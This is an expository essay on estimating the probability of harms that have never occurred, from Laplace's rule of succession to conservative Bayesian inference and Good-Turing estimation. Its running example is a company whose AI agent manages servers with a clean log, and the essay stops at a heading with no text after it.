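David Hume wrote in 1739 that anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise only probable would appear ridiculous. Richard Price disagreed in an appendix to Thomas Bayes's essay on chance, which Price published in 1764 after Bayes died. He imagined a person new to the world who has watched the sun return a million times. Price calculated that this person could give odds of 2 to the millionth power to one that the sun was likely to return.

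Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, explains that Price calculated the odds that the sun's chance of returning is above one half, not the odds of the next sunrise. The company could likewise be almost certain that more than half of its exposures are safe, but that would not help anyone decide whether to run the next one.

Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds of the sun rising the next day at 1,826,214 to one. People have mocked him for this ever since, usually leaving out his next sentence, where he said that the number is incomparably greater for someone who knows the principle that governs days and seasons.

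The serious objections are to the uniform prior and to the idea that repeated success is enough to predict more of it. Before any trials, the rule gives every event a probability of one half, so it would have given the company's agent an even chance of destroying everything on its first action with the credentials. John Maynard Keynes asked in 1921 whether someone who knows no Arabic should think every statement in Arabic as likely to be true as false. The logician John Venn, in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), gave examples in which past successes make the next one less likely. The same could be true for the company if every clean-up job deletes one more of the spare backups, because each successful job would leave fewer copies to survive a mistake in the next.

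Keynes also cited a calculation by a German philosopher, Bobek, that the sun has no more than a two-thirds chance of rising every day for the next 4,000 years. Zabell corrects this to 56%. The corrected figure comes from the same formula as the company's even chance and is just as hard to believe.

Venn's main target was the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who had spread Laplace's ideas in England and had already answered this kind of ridicule. In 1847 De Morgan wrote that the probabilities from the rule are "merely minima which may be augmented by other sources of knowledge". Astronomy, for example, raises the probability of a sunrise far above Laplace's figure. By the same reasoning, 1/(n+2) would be a maximum for the probability of a harm, and other knowledge could only lower it. This is too optimistic for the company, because other knowledge can also raise the estimate. The company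 knows of 20 mistaken deletions of live data and may know of flaws in its backup arrangements.

Venn had found that a reason to treat past and future cases alike was missing. Boole had made a related point in 1854, that the rule applies only if observing events is like drawing balls from an urn. According to Zabell, the English logician W. E. Johnson gave this condition a precise form, exchangeability, in 1924. The company can partly check whether it holds.

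### Checking the assumptions against the log

The log contains no total losses, but the order of its 40 lesser incidents can help show whether the risk changed over time. If the incidents are spread randomly through the log, each quarter should contain about 10, give or take 3. If the last quarter contained 25, the servers would probably have become more dangerous, and the early clean exposures would make them look safer than they are now. Incidents may also come in bunches, for example when the agent sends one faulty command to 50 machines. Exposures in such a bunch succeed or fail together, so the number of independent trials is closer to the number of bunches than to the number of exposures.

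The company can test for trends and bunching by shuffling the incidents across the log many times and counting how often a shuffled log is as uneven as the real one. An even spread is only weak reassurance, because the risk of a total loss may depend on something that does not affect lesser incidents, such as the age of the backups.

Conditions must also stay the same after the record ends. Littlewood and Strigini report that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure for one environment into one for another. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, which could do any amount of harm. If the company replaced the agent's model after action 600,000, and exposures were spread evenly, only 40,000 exposures tested the current model. The bound from these alone is 7.5 in 100,000. The older exposures are still some evidence,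 but working out how much would require a measure of how similar two systems are, and Littlewood and Strigini found none.

The signs of changed conditions are new version numbers, new permissions and a different mix of commands. Sometimes the cases themselves change. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that runs short of beds with heart monitors and starts putting low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks in ordinary beds. After 100 such patients, none has had a cardiac arrest. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the rate for patients like these. If the shortage gets worse and doctors start sending sicker patients to the ordinary beds, the record no longer applies.

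Incomplete recording weakens the evidence from a clean log. If each loss is logged with probability r, the probability of a clean log is $(1-rp)^n$, and the bound rises to 3/(rn). If r is one half, the company's bound doubles to 6 in 100,000 per exposure. Even a total loss can go unrecorded if the log is on the same servers, because the loss could destroy the log as well, and the new log would start out clean. Warning signs include gaps in the numbering of entries, weeks in which nobody filed even a minor incident, and file-restore requests that match no logged incident.

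The last assumption is that nobody chose this record because it was clean. Suppose the agent's vendor has 20 customers, each with 100,000 exposures and a true rate of 3 losses per 100,000. Each customer has a 5% chance of a clean record, so there is a 64% chance that at least one has a clean record the vendor can show to buyers. All 20 together would have had about 60 losses. The same can happen in surgery if surgeons publish their results only when nobody has died.

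The start date of a single log may reveal this kind of selection. If the log begins just after a serious incident or a move to new servers, somebody may have left out the bad part. A log also cannot show what happened at companies that closed because they lost their data. The remedy is to ask for every record of the same kind, including those that ended early, and to choose the period before looking at the results.

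### How much testing a very low rate needs

Even if all four assumptions hold, the rule of three implies that it takes 3/p trials without the harm to show that its rate is below p.

| Rate to demonstrate, per exposure | Clean exposures needed at 95% confidence | Multiple of the company's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 30 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 |
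| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 30,000 |

A system that only just meets the target will probably fail the test. At a true rate of one in a billion, 3 billion trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one loss. To have a 90% chance of passing, the system would need a rate of about one in 28 billion.

Some real safety requirements set rates this low. The best-known requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this still leaves about a 10% chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so the requirement hardly seems too strict. But regulators exempted software faults from it because no method could verify that software met it, and relied on good engineering practice instead.

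Littlewood and Strigini modeled failures in continuous time, with a prior meant to represent ignorance. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is $t_0/(t_0+t)$, so the system has an even chance of running another $t_0$ hours without failure. An even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours first, or about 114,000 years. A shorter test is enough only if the engineer already strongly believes the system is reliable. In one of their examples, an engineer needs an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand. The engineer would have to be almost that confident before the test, and the result would barely change that confidence.

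Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, reached the same conclusion by calculating the wait for the first failure. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission, the average wait is 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

Engineers have looked for ways around the limit. They can test a program, repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Engineers can also cite the development team's past successes. Littlewood and Strigini apply Laplace's rule to whole projects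 and find that after ten successes in a row, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next project falls short.

Even with redundant software, engineers have to estimate the rate of a failure they may never see in testing. Separate teams can write three versions of a program and combine them by majority vote, so that the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, any given pair fails together about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli consider a case where the true rate of joint failure is one in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would most likely show no joint failures, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Experiments with real programs give reason to doubt independence. In the best known, 27 versions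 of a program ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than independence would predict.

Computers have since become fast enough to run large numbers of trials. If the company ran its agent on simulated servers at 1,000 exposures a second, 3 billion would take 35 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that faster machines had made it easier to run enough trials. The doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that judges each test is correct.

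That doubt can limit how low the estimate can go. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the judging program cannot recognise a total loss, and that without any testing the company would have guessed a rate of 1 in 10,000 per exposure. If the program cannot recognise one, the clean tests are no evidence, and the company has no reason to change its guess. The overall estimate therefore cannot fall below 1% of 1 in 10,000, which is one in a million, however many clean tests the company runs.

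Littlewood and Strigini said in 2011 that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. In 1993, they had suggested that designers try to avoid needing extreme reliability from software. They gave the example of British nuclear guidelines, which let nobody assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant also needed separate safety mechanisms. The company could do the same by keeping a copy of its data that the agent's credentials cannot reach.

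## Choosing a prior that the data cannot correct

A clean record makes high rates of harm implausible. The prior mostly determines how probable the remaining rates are, and for some theories a longer record makes no difference.

### Why a longer record may not help

Suppose two theories, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, give the logged data D the same likelihood and disagree only about a harm that D does not contain. Dividing the posterior of one by the posterior of the other removes the denominator they share, and the equal likelihoods then cancel:

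$$\frac{P(\tau_1 \mid D)}{P(\tau_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(\tau_1)\,P(D \mid \tau_1)}{P(\tau_2)\,P(D \mid \tau_2)} = \frac{P(\tau_1)}{P(\tau_2)}$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds, whether D holds a thousand cases or a trillion.

One theory might be that the company's backup store blocks every request that would complete a total loss. Another might be that the block stops working once the store is more than 95% full. If the store has never been more than 80% full, both theories give the log the same probability. Someone who starts with odds of nine to one in favour of the first theory still has those odds after a million clean actions at those levels. If such a request then arrives when the store is 96% full, the probability of a total loss is 1 in 10, which comes entirely from the prior. The company could get evidence that would change this probability by filling a test store to 96% and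 sending the request.

The same problem arises, less severely, with very low rates. The company's 100,000 clean exposures shift the odds between rates of 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 billion by only about 1%.

### Three priors and one clean log

Laplace's rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary harm and one imaginary clean case to the record and taking the relative frequency. Statisticians call this additive smoothing and call the imaginary cases pseudocounts. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the uniform prior behind the rule as common in safety applications and as "generally conservative", because its mean is one half.

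But a prior that is uniform over the rate is not uniform over the rate's square root or its logarithm, and nothing in the problem says which scale to use. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a way of constructing priors that gives the same answer on every scale. For a yes-or-no event, his prior is proportional to $p^{-1/2}(1-p)^{-1/2}$, which amounts to half an imaginary case of each outcome. After n clean trials, the probability of harm on the next one is

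$$\frac{1/2}{n+1}$$

or 5 in ten million for the company's million actions. The probability that m further actions are all clean is about $\sqrt{n/(n+m)}$. For another million actions that is 0.71, which leaves a 29% chance of at least one total loss.

Both priors give zero probability to the harm being impossible, because each spreads its probability smoothly over the possible rates and leaves none on the single value p = 0. Under either prior, a harm is therefore practically certain given enough future trials. Zabell reports that when the philosopher C. D. Broad derived a similar result in 1918, for balls drawn from an urn, people saw it as a serious setback for attempts to use probability to justify induction. The result implied that observing any realistic number of black ravens would not make it probable that all ravens are black.

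The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a remedy in 1932, which Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, reconstruct. It puts half the prior probability on the harm being impossible and spreads the other half uniformly over all rates. If the harm is impossible, n clean trials have probability 1. If it is possible, they have probability

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

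The posterior probability that the harm is possible is therefore

$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{n+1}}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{n+1}} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

If it is possible, Laplace's rule applies and the next trial causes harm with probability 1/(n+2). Multiplying the two gives Haldane's rule, $1/(n+2)^2$. For m further trials, the chance of at least one harm is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}\cdot\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

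The table counts all 1,000,000 actions as trials, so that only the prior varies.

| Prior | Harm on the next action | At least one total loss in the next million | Probability of the clean log, before seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 1 in a million | 50% | 1 in a million |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 2 million | 29% | 1 in 1,800 |
| Haldane's rule | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 |

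Wagenmakers and colleagues consider Haldane's answer closer to common sense. After ten confirmations of a general law and no exceptions, Laplace's rule gives only an even chance that the next eleven cases will also conform, whereas Haldane's gives 96%. Haldane's answer is attractive for a law of nature, but to use it, the company would need a reason to think a total loss might be strictly impossible.

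Most of the drop to one in a trillion comes from the uniform half of the prior. Even if the company gave "impossible" only 1%, the rule would put the risk of the next action at about 1 in 10 billion. The uniform half looks cautious on its own, but it puts all but a millionth of its probability on rates above one in a million. A million clean actions rule out nearly all of those rates, which leaves little except impossibility. If the company kept half on "impossible" and put the other half on a rate of 1 in a billion, the log would hardly change these weights, and the next action would carry a risk of 1 in 2 billion, 500 times Haldane's figure.

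Haldane's rule is also more sensitive to miscounted trials than the uniform prior or Jeffreys's prior. If we count only the 100,000 exposures and forecast for another 100,000, the forecasts from those two priors stay the same. Haldane's forecast rises tenfold, to 1 in 200,000, because the 900,000 actions that could not have reached the backups no longer count as evidence that the harm is impossible.

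Choosing the prior that best predicted the log, as shown in the last column of the table, leads to an estimate of zero, just as endless training does. This is because moving prior weight to lower rates always improves the prediction of a record without the harm. Haldane's prior beats the uniform one by 500,000 to 1 on this test, but a prior that puts all its weight on "impossible" does better still, since it gives the clean log probability 1.

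Another prior is also named after Haldane. It is proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, and *Robust Estimators under the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* lists it as the case with no pseudocounts. The area under this curve is infinite, so the prior is "improper", meaning it is not a probability distribution. If the data contain both outcomes, the posterior is proper. After n trials without harm, though, the posterior is proportional to $(1-p)^{n-1}/p$, which has infinite area near p = 0, so it is still improper. Software that applies the smoothing formula anyway, with pseudocounts of zero, outputs 0/n, which is zero.

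### How the list of categories changes the answer

Smoothing extends to any number of categories. If category j has occurred $n_j$ times in n cases and gets $k_j$ pseudocounts, out of k in total, its probability on the next case is

$$\frac{n_j+k_j}{n+k}$$

The logician W. E. Johnson justified this formula in the 1920s. As Wagenmakers and colleagues recount, he assumed at least three categories, exchangeable cases and no sequence with probability zero. He also assumed that a category's probability depends only on its own count and the total number of cases. Under these assumptions, either the past carries no information about the future or the formula holds. His theorem does not fix the pseudocounts, and when a harm has a count of zero, its pseudocount alone determines the numerator.

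A uniform prior gives every category one pseudocount, so the estimate depends on how many categories somebody has listed. With two categories, "total loss" and "no total loss", the company gets one in a million per action. If it instead divides total losses into 1,000 subtypes, according to which of 1,000 backup files goes last, their combined probability becomes

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000+1{,}001} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

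The servers have not changed, but the company should now expect about a thousand total losses in the next million actions. Jeffreys's prior, which adds half a pseudocount to each category, has the same defect and gives a probability of 1 in 2,000.

One partial repair is to fix the total number of pseudocounts and share them equally among the categories. With a total of one, the estimate is 1 in 2 million for the two categories and 1 in a million after the split, so the split doubles the estimate instead of raising it a thousandfold. Before there is any data, however, the split still raises the probability of a total loss from 50% to 99.9%.

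The uniform prior is hard to justify even if the company must define its categories by cause. That rule does exclude arbitrary lists, such as one that divides total loss into a thousand categories by the last file to disappear, since the file's name makes no difference to how the loss happens. The company would instead list three kinds of total loss, because a mistaken deletion, an attacker and a faulty synchronisation job are different mechanisms. But to count the causes, the company has to know how total losses happen, and it turned to a uniform prior because it lacked that knowledge. The count also depends on how finely the company divides the causes, since a synchronisation job can fail through a wrong clock or a full disk. Even a complete list of causes would give no reason to think them equally likely.

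### An interval instead of a number

*Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) describes two principles for someone who has no relevant information. Under the symmetry principle, they should favour no category over another. Under the embedding principle, the probability they give an event should not depend on which alternatives are listed with it. A uniform prior satisfies the first principle but, as the 1,000 subtypes show, violates the second. The statistician Peter Walley proved in 1991 that the only coherent model satisfying both gives every event that is neither certain nor impossible a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1.

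A range from 0 to 1 is honest but useless. Walley's practical substitute, the imprecise Dirichlet model, fixes only the total number of pseudocounts, s, and allows every way of dividing them among the categories. If $t_j$ is the share that goes to category j, the formula above becomes $(n_j+st_j)/(n+s)$. For a harm with a count of zero, letting the share run from 0 to 1 gives

$$0 \;\le\; P(\text{harm on the next case}) \;\le\; \frac{s}{n+s}$$

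With s = 2, the company's interval is 0 to 2 in a million per action. Splitting the harm into 1,000 subtypes doesn't change this interval, because their combined share still runs from 0 to 1. The interval for the probability of at least one total loss in the next million actions is 0 to about 75%.

The lower limit stays at 0 however long the record is, because the model always allows a division of the pseudocounts that gives the harm none. The model therefore can't be used to show that the harm has at least some small probability, and a guardrail can use only the upper limit. That limit is roughly proportional to s, which someone has to choose. Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2.

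*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) gives an example from reliability engineering in which s = 2 is much too low. In 36 recorded failures of a system with four redundant components, 35 involved a single component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. The analyst's prior estimate was that 0.5% of failures would involve all four. With s = 2, the 36 cases reduced this to less than 0.03%, which Troffaes and colleagues judged far too close to zero. They recommend asking the analyst how many single failures it would take to halve the upper probability of a multiple failure, and using the answer as the upper value of s. An answer of 10 raised the upper estimate for failures of all four components to 0.11%.

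Asking the same question of the company shows that s = 2 is a bold choice. With no data, the upper limit is 1, and two clean actions halve it. If the company would want 1,000 clean actions before halving the limit, it should set s to 1,000, and the upper limit after a million clean actions is then about 1 in 1,000.

The model can also fail to learn at all. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) proves that when outcomes are observed only indirectly, predictions that start with the full range from 0 to 1 can still have that range after the data arrive. Suppose the company's log has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing any given loss. Some permitted priors put so much weight on near-certain harm that a million missed losses remain the likelier explanation of a clean log. The upper limit then never falls below 1. The company can avoid this by capping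 the harm's share of the pseudocounts in advance, but the cap is again prior information.

### Borrowing a prior from similar harms

The company can also get prior information from the measured rates of similar harms elsewhere. Suppose a group of similar harms has an average rate v, and that this average deserves as much weight as u exposures. The weight is large if rates within the group vary little. With a suitable prior, the estimate after n clean exposures is

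$$\frac{uv}{u+n}$$

In an invented example, firms that let AI agents manage their servers average one total loss in 100,000 exposures, and this prior is given the weight of 100,000 exposures. The company's own 100,000 exposures without a loss then halve the estimated rate to 5 in a million. Firms with professionally managed backups average one loss in 10 million exposures, with a weight of 10 million exposures. With that prior, the company's estimate is about 1 in 10 million per exposure, a fiftieth of the first estimate. The company belongs to both groups. This is the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different rates, and the data do not determine which class to use. A narrower class contains firms more like the company but fewer of them, and the narrowest contains only the company, which has had no losses.

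When events are common, a poor choice of class has little effect on the estimate. Troffaes and colleagues give a fictional example of two power lines that had 14 failures between them in 12 years. National statistics put the failure rate of similar lines between 0.175 and 0.525 a year, a threefold range. Combining the two, with the statistics weighted as three years of observation, narrowed the range to 0.54 to 0.58. If the lines had never failed, the same formula would have given 0.019 to 0.058, which is still a threefold range. With a count of zero, any error in the borrowed rate produces the same proportional error in the estimate.

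Data on the class can mislead too. The company might take its 12 kinds of lesser incident as the class, but each is on the list because it happened at least once. A prior fitted to them leaves out every kind too rare to have occurred, so it will probably put the rate of a total loss too high. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, describe a difficulty in the other direction, which is that an engineer may want to cite earlier products from the same team as fault-free, but a product can run for years without trouble and still contain faults. They also note that nobody has systematically collected failure probabilities for similar software, and that one can never be sure the current product isn't an anomaly.

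### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Strigini and Povyakalo propose a method, called conservative Bayesian inference, that does not need a complete prior. The assessor states only the probability that the system has no fault that could cause the failure in question. Of all the priors consistent with that belief, the assessor then uses the one that gives the worst forecast. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that this prior puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate. That rate is near 1/n, because a much higher rate would have produced failures in the record and a much lower one would add little future risk.

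Suppose the company gives a probability of one half to a total loss being impossible, as in Haldane's rule. Let x be the probability that a million actions are all clean at the single alternative rate. The probability that the next million are clean, given that the last million were, is

$$\frac{\tfrac12+\tfrac12x^2}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12x} = \frac{1+x^2}{1+x}$$

This is lowest at $x=\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$, which corresponds to a rate of about 0.9 in a million, and its value there is 0.83. The worst-case chance of at least one total loss is therefore 17%. Haldane's rule gives 1 in 2 million from the same log and the same half on "impossible", so the treatment of the other half accounts for a factor of more than 300,000. (The earlier example with a locked and a fragile backup store also gave 17%, because the rate chosen for the fragile store happened to lie close to the worst one.)

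The worst prior depends on the question. For the next action alone, the worst alternative rate is about 1.3 in a million, and the chance of harm is 2.8 in ten million. If the company reused that rate to forecast the next million actions, it would get a 16% chance of harm, which is lower than the true worst case. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns about this mistake, which always makes the forecast too optimistic. Strigini and Povyakalo make a related point about priors that only look pessimistic. If the alternative to "impossible" were a loss on one exposure in ten, a hundred clean exposures would make the company almost certain that it was safe.

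The assessor can state more than one belief. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the problem for any number of ranges of the failure rate, each with a stated probability. With more and narrower ranges, the result approaches that of a complete prior. Specifying less detail can greatly increase the testing required. Under a uniform prior, software has to handle 4,602 demands without failure before the probability that it handles the next 46 reaches 99%. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000, the same claim takes 46,861 demands, about ten times as many.

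Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use the method to borrow evidence from similar conditions. In their numerical example, a self-driving car that has driven in winter without failure will now drive in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the probability of failure per driving scenario is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, the worst-case confidence that the summer rate is below 1 in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's stated beliefs limit how far winter evidence applies to summer.

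The company could reason the same way after moving to new servers. This reasoning is harder to apply when the agent's model changes, because the example holds the system fixed and varies only its surroundings.

Engineers can also use worst-case forecasts to decide how far to extend a system's use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a vehicle enters service in stages and each stage without a failure tightens the forecast for the next. For the company, the worst-case chance of a total loss is 17% over the next million actions but under 3% over the next 100,000. The company could approve the shorter run first and then recalculate.

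One objection to the worst prior is that nobody believes it. It rules out almost every possible rate, so a total loss either cannot happen or happens at exactly 0.9 in a million. Salako and Muhammad reply that it is the least favourable prior consistent with the assessor's beliefs, not a description of them. That defence is fair if the forecast serves as a limit, but it would be a mistake to use the forecast as a best estimate, for example when comparing the risk of a total loss with the downside of delaying an update.

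The worst case also covers only what the calculation leaves open, and the basic version assumes independent trials with a constant rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to assessors who doubt these assumptions, and Salako and Muhammad report from this line of work that small departures from independence can change the result significantly. If the company had stated only the probability that a total loss is impossible, one actual loss would also reduce the worst-case probability of further clean operation to zero, however many clean actions came before it. To avoid that, the company would have to state further beliefs about how the probability is spread over the rates above zero.

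Salako and Muhammad concede that for extremely low failure rates, an assessor's stated beliefs strongly influence the result. In the company's case, raising the probability that a total loss is impossible from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the worst-case forecast for the next million actions from 17% to under 3%. The company cannot use the clean log to justify that change, because the calculation already includes it. It would need separate evidence, such as a proof that the backup store's code never deletes the last copy.

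## Reserving probability for kinds of harm nobody has listed

Laplace's rule requires a complete list of outcomes. With 12 kinds of incident on the company's list and 40 incidents in the log, the rule gives a kind that has occurred $n_j$ times a probability of $(n_j+1)/52$ of being next. The 12 probabilities add up to 1, so the 41st incident would have to be of a known kind. This is hard to believe, because new kinds of incident kept turning up in the company's log.

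The company can assign a prior probability to a total loss or model its causes, but it can do neither for a harm that nobody has thought of. It can still estimate the probability that the next incident will be of a new kind.

### De Morgan's black ball

Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for this in 1838. After N cases, with t known kinds, kind j has probability $(n_j+1)/(N+t+1)$ of coming next. That leaves

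$$P(\text{new kind}) = \frac{1}{N+t+1}$$

For 40 incidents and 12 kinds this is 1/53, or 1.9%.

De Morgan did not make clear why anyone should accept the rule, and it was not obvious that its step-by-step probabilities fit together into one probability distribution over whole sequences. Zabell shows that they do by describing an urn that produces them. The urn starts with one black ball and t balls of different colours, one for each known kind. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. If it was coloured, they add another ball of that colour, and if it was black, they add a ball of an entirely new colour. After N draws the urn holds N+t+1 balls, including one black ball and $n_j+1$ balls for each kind j on the original list. Because this procedure can be carried out, its probabilities must be consistent with each other.

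In the urn model, t stays fixed at the number of kinds known before sampling, whereas De Morgan let t grow as new kinds appeared. Suppose the company starts with no list. If t grows, the chance that the second incident repeats the first and the third is new is 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/6. The chance that the second is new and the third repeats it is 1/3 × 2/5, or 2/15. Both sequences contain two incidents of one kind and one of another, so the order of the incidents affects the probability, and exchangeability fails. With t fixed at 0, both chances are 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6.

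The figure of 1/53 is therefore right if the company had listed all 12 kinds before the log began. If it compiled the list from the log, t is 0 and the rule gives 1/41, or 2.4%.

### Grouping cases without naming them

Exchangeability, as defined for a fixed list, concerns sequences of named outcomes, but nobody can assign a probability to a sequence that includes a kind of harm they have never thought of. They also cannot treat all conceivable kinds alike, because equal probabilities for infinitely many kinds cannot add up to 1.

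In the 1970s, the English mathematician J. F. C. Kingman worked with partitions, which record only which cases are of the same kind. Treated as a partition, the company's log divides 40 incidents into 12 groups. If the mistaken deletions count as one kind, there is one group of 20, seven groups of one, and four groups that together contain the other 13. A partition is exchangeable if any two divisions with the same group sizes have the same probability. A person can assign these probabilities before knowing what any of the groups will be.

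Kingman proved that anyone with exchangeable beliefs about an unlimited series of cases reasons as if the kind of each case were drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution. Some kinds have a positive probability and keep recurring. Any remaining probability is spread over a continuous range of kinds, none of which occurs twice. So a kind of incident that has occurred once will either recur without end or never recur, and the company cannot yet tell which is true of its seven such kinds. If one-off kinds have a total probability of 5%, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind never falls below 5%, however long the log becomes.

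Kingman also found a natural prior for partitions, and it grows out of a repair from the discussion of category lists, which fixed the total number of pseudocounts and shared them equally. Let the total be θ and let the number of categories grow without limit. Each unseen category's share shrinks to nothing, but together they keep θ, so

$$P(\text{kind } j) = \frac{n_j}{N+\theta}, \qquad P(\text{new kind}) = \frac{\theta}{N+\theta}$$

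When θ = 1, this is De Morgan's rule for someone who starts without a list. Zabell concludes that the rule is far from arbitrary. But the prior rules out kinds of harm that only ever happen once, and θ = 1 is still a choice. With that value, we would expect about 4 kinds of harm in 40 incidents, but the company has seen 12.

### Kinds seen exactly once

The other classical estimate came out of codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Alan Turing noticed that the number of kinds seen once, twice and so on carries information about the kinds not yet seen. His statistical assistant, I. J. Good, published the method in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of all kinds absent from the sample, is

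$$\hat M = \frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{n}$$

To see why, take one incident out of the log and ask whether the other 39 include one of the same kind. They do not if the incident is the only one of its kind. This is true of 7 of the 40, so 7 of them would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest. More formally, a kind with probability p occurs exactly once in n cases with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. Dividing by n and summing over all kinds gives

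$$E[\hat M] = \sum p\,(1-p)^{n-1}$$

Each term is the probability that a kind is absent from n−1 cases and then appears in the next one. So the estimate is, on average, exactly right for a sample of n−1 cases.

For the company, this gives a 7/40, or 17.5%, chance that the next incident is of a new kind. Counting all actions as cases gives a 7 in a million chance that the next action causes an incident of a new kind. The two figures agree because 40 in a million actions cause an incident, and 17.5% of 40 is 7.

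Good-Turing puts the chance of novelty about nine times as high as De Morgan's 1/53. A rule with two parameters, due to the probabilist Jim Pitman and to Zabell, explains the gap. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, describes it with an urn in which every discovery also adds to the weight of the black balls. With K kinds seen so far,

$$P(\text{new kind}) = \frac{\alpha K+\theta}{N+\theta}$$

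where α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0, past discoveries have no effect on the chance of further ones, and θ = 1 gives De Morgan's rule again. A positive α means that a log full of surprises makes more surprises likely. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, show that for a broad class of distributions, the share of kinds seen exactly once is a good estimate of α in large samples. For the company this is 7/12. With θ = 0, the rule then gives (7/12 × 12)/40, which is exactly the Good-Turing estimate.

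The table also includes a version with α = 0 and θ = 5.4, the value of θ that gives an expected 12 kinds in 40 incidents. The last column is for the case where the next million actions cause another 40 incidents.

| Rule | Next incident is of a new kind | New kind of incident, per million actions | New kinds expected in the next 40 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Morgan, 12 kinds listed beforehand | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.6 |
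| De Morgan, no list beforehand | 2.4% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| α = 0, θ fitted to the 12 kinds | 12% | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Good-Turing | 17.5% | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The final entry comes from Ben-Hamou and colleagues' formula for the number of kinds in a sample twice as large. The company can check these forecasts, unlike most of the estimates it needs. Three new kinds among the next ten incidents would be strong evidence against De Morgan's rule. For now, the 12 kinds already in the log favour the higher figures and count against the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2, whose upper limit on the probability of a new kind is 2/42, or 4.8%.

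### What the company still does not know

None of these figures can be used to predict what the new kind will be. The missing mass covers every kind of harm absent from the log, including total loss, so the 7 in a million is a combined figure for total loss and all the kinds nobody has listed. We cannot use the log to divide it between them.

It doesn't measure severity either. A new kind of incident could be as minor as a misnamed folder or as serious as the collapse of the company. The rule of succession can be applied to the kinds themselves, but the result depends almost entirely on a uniform prior over the share of kinds that are disastrous, and nobody has a reason to believe that prior. None of the 12 kinds seen so far was a disaster, so the rule gives the next new kind a 1/14 probability of being one. With six new kinds expected in the next million actions, the chance of at least one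 disaster would be about a third. This calculation also assumes that kinds rare enough to be missing from the log are similar in severity to the common ones.

The estimate also depends on how the company sorts its incidents. If an engineer decides that two of the seven single incidents had the same cause, only five kinds remain that occurred once, and the chance of a new kind falls to 12.5%. If instead the 20 mistaken deletions had 20 different causes, the chance rises to 27/40, or 67.5%. A company that merges categories until every kind has occurred at least twice gets an estimate of zero, which all these methods were meant to avoid. Partitions remove the need to name kinds in advance, but someone still has to judge which incidents are alike, preferably before seeing how that judgement changes the estimate.

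Finally, the incidents have to be exchangeable. If five of the seven single incidents happened after the company replaced the agent's model, the current chance of a new kind of harm is probably well above 17.5%. If all seven date from the first month, it is probably below 17.5%.

### Why no estimator works for every distribution

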